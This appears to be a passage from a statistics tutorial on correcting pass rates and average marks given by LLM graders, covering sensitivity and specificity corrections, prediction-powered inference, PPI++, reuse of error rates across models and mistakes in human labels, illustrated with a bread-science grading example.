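In the bread example, with 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the margin of error is 8.7 points. Leaving out the last two terms would give a misleading 4.4. Having the grader mark a million more answers would reduce the margin only to 7.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

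Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which adds a small-sample adjustment, on a simulated grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. With 1,000 graded and 200 labelled answers, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate. Their intervals can still be wide. For six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, the average widths were 18 to 27 points.

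To make the interval narrower, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then dividing the rest of the budget so that

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac1p - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}.$$

The table compares ways to use 200 labels with the bread grader, assuming that it can mark an unlimited number of answers.

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin if 60% deserve to pass | Margin if 95% deserve to pass |
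|---|---|---|
| Correction, 100 good and 100 bad answers | 7.5 points | 10.6 points |
| Correction, split by the rule above | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Correction, random sample | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Human pass rate on a random sample, no grader | 6.8 | 3.0 |

The rule improves on an equal split, but a random sample does just as well or better here. The rule assumes a nearly perfect grader, which this one isn't. It can also take much more labelling than the budget suggests, because nobody knows which answers are bad until someone has labelled them. At a true pass rate of 95%, the rule requires 36 bad answers, and finding them would take about 720 labels.

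More surprisingly, the teachers' marks alone give a better estimate in the last row than the corrected grader does. Lee and colleagues find that when sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the marks alone are better at every true pass rate. When both are 90%, the corrected grader is better only for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

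The correction allows the labelled answers to come from a stronger or weaker class, as long as the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both classes. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with a true pass rate of 50% and varied the rate among the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates they tried, only theirs stayed unbiased.

### Reusing labels to compare models

Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every new model can make comparisons between models less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose two models both write good bread answers 60% of the time, but the second states its points more plainly, so the grader's sensitivity is 90% on its answers and 80% on the first model's. Specificity is 90% for both. The grader passes 52% of the first model's answers and 58% of the second's. Correcting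 both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 69%, which increases the second model's false lead from 6 points to 9. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by $J$, so the correction magnifies false differences along with real ones.

Fiedler found the same problem with real answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The answers came from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right option. The labels came from the answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

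| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference (explained below), used the same total number of labels as the shared correction. The correction with separate error rates used twice as many.

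In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was the better model. Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates were wrong for Gemma. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number made the interval too wide to be useful. Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead.

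Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between them with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In the maths results, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction still gave Gemma a significant deficit that didn't exist. The check also needs labelled answers from both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling.

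### Using limits on the error rates

A tester who doesn't know a grader's exact error rates may still know their approximate range. If the bread grader's sensitivity is between 75% and 85% and its specificity between 85% and 95%, a raw pass rate of 52% means that between 53% and 67% of answers deserve to pass, apart from sampling error.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with a small labelled sample. The method finds the true failure rate, detection rate and false alarm rate that together make the observed verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within the limits. The limits could come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they come from the labelled sample, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. The method therefore still needs labels, but makes better use of them.

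On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, including PPI++, which is roughly the improvement expected from a tenth more labels. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

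If the limits are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data under the same limits won't fix it. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimate more than an error in the detection rate, because most of the answers are sound. Their mathematical analysis covers only error rates fixed at single values, so the support for limits taken from the data comes from the experiments.

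### Prediction-powered inference for numerical scores

For marks from 0 to 10, the tester can correct the average directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small labelled sample to measure the average error and subtract it from the result for the large unlabelled one:

$$\hat\mu = \bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} - (\bar g_{\text{labelled}} - \bar h_{\text{labelled}}),$$

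where $\bar g$ is the grader's average mark and $\bar h$ the teachers'. Suppose the bread grader gives 2,000 answers an average of 7.4. Teachers mark another 100, chosen at random, and the grader's marks for these are 0.4 higher than theirs on average. The estimate for the class is 7.0.

With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled answers, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_{g-h}^2}{n} + \frac{s_g^2}{N}},$$

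where $s_{g-h}$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the grader's marks and the teachers', and $s_g$ that of the grader's marks. If the grader's and teachers' marks each have a standard deviation of 2, and the differences have one of 1, the margin is 0.21 marks. The teachers' 100 marks alone would give 0.39. But if the differences have a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin is 0.50, so the tester would do better to ignore the grader.

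*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda(\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar g_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The data determine the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth, where $r$ is the correlation between the grader's and teachers' marks and $N_{\text{total}}$ includes the labelled answers:

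$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2(1-n/N_{\text{total}})}.$$

The more accurate grader above has a correlation of 0.875 with the teachers, which makes 100 labels worth about 370. The less accurate one has a correlation of 0.22, which makes them worth about 105. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a grader if $r^2$ is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. The tester should aim for at least 30 labels for each group compared, and never have fewer than 15.

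The method doesn't require an accurate grader. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions make the result less precise but not invalid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method in simulations where all the graders fail on the same 8% of items. The method's intervals remained valid because people checked a random selection of items, including some of that 8%.

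The labelled answers have to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so constructed cases can't serve as the labelled sample. The compressed bread grader scores its ladder 1.4 marks too high on average, but it is right on average for a class whose true average is 7.7. If the tester used the ladder as the labelled sample, the method would subtract 1.4 marks from an average that was already correct.

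Real answers from another class can cause the same problem. In a class where 30% deserve to pass, the grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity passes 31%, so its pass rate is one point too high. Subtracting that point from the 52% it passes in the stronger class gives 51%, but 60% of that class deserve to pass. Rogan and Gladen's correction would give 60%. It suits labels from an older or different class, provided that the grader's error rates haven't changed, while PPI++ suits a fresh random sample.

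Arawjo shows that, without a correction, models' scores can suggest a difference that human scores don't support, using 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The average of six models' scores agreed fairly well with trained raters on a labelled sample (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). An ordinary test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the difference was not significant in the raters' scores for all the essays (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. With 30 labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

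Researchers have also adapted the method to search engines. People usually label single documents, but the quality measure applies to a whole page of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates the calculation to account for this difference.

### Mistakes in the human marks

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Suppose teachers make the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, independently of the grader. If 60% of the answers deserve to pass, the teachers pass 58%. Measured against their decisions, the bread grader's sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 80%, and its specificity 80% instead of 90%. Correcting the raw pass rate of 52% with these figures gives 58%, the rate the teachers would have reported if they had marked every answer.

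The error is larger when nearly all the answers are good. If 95% deserve to pass, the same teachers pass only 86%. About two-thirds of the answers they fail are actually good, so the grader appears wrong when it passes them. Its specificity appears to be 43%, although it is really 90%. A tester who reused the 43% figure for another class would get a badly wrong result.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the grader's true error rates if the people's error rates are known and the grader and the people make mistakes independently. Their mistakes may well not be independent, because a fluent answer with little substance can mislead both a teacher and a language model. To estimate the teachers' error rates, the tester could slip constructed cases into their marking, as exam boards do with seeds. Teachers will probably make fewer mistakes on these than on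 students' answers, so the estimated rates are best treated as minimums.

Having two teachers mark each answer and settle their disagreements reduces the bias in pass rates. For average marks, marking more answers once is often better, because random errors cancel out in an average and students usually differ from one another much more than teachers do. If the standard deviation is 2 for the answers' true marks and 0.7 for each teacher's errors, marking 200 answers once gives a margin of error of 0.29 marks, while marking 100 answers twice gives 0.40. Neither approach helps if all the teachers are half a mark too harsh, because the corrected average will then be half a mark too low.

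### Dividing the work between the two tests

A random sample of real answers is the right way to measure how good a class's work is and how common each mistake is. Constructed cases are better for rare mistakes. If 1% of students write that dough rises because its water boils, a random sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of containing no example. Constructed cases also suit regression checks, which show whether a change to the grader has broken something that used to work. The tester can reuse the same cases, like an anchor set, after every new prompt or model version.

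The labelled answers can also suggest new cases. Suppose a student writes that "the dough gets strong and the bubbles stay". Two teachers agree that this is worth one mark for the gluten point, but the grader gives none. The tester can put the sentence into several different answers to find out whether the wording is the problem. Each answer should also have a version that deserves both marks, such as "the gluten gets strong and traps the bubbles", and one that deserves none, such as "the dough gets strong and tastes better". Otherwise the tester might fix the mistake by making the grader too generous.

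Adding cases drawn from the grader's mistakes will tend to lower its pass rate on the collection, even if the grader hasn't changed. To compare two versions of a grader, the tester should therefore run both on the same cases.

As with constructed cases, answers used to tune the grader can't give a fair measure of its errors. Arawjo warns that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. With 300 marked answers, a tester might use 100 to find mistakes and build new cases, and not look at the other 200 until the grader is finished. If the results on those 200 lead to another revision, the next estimate needs a new sample.
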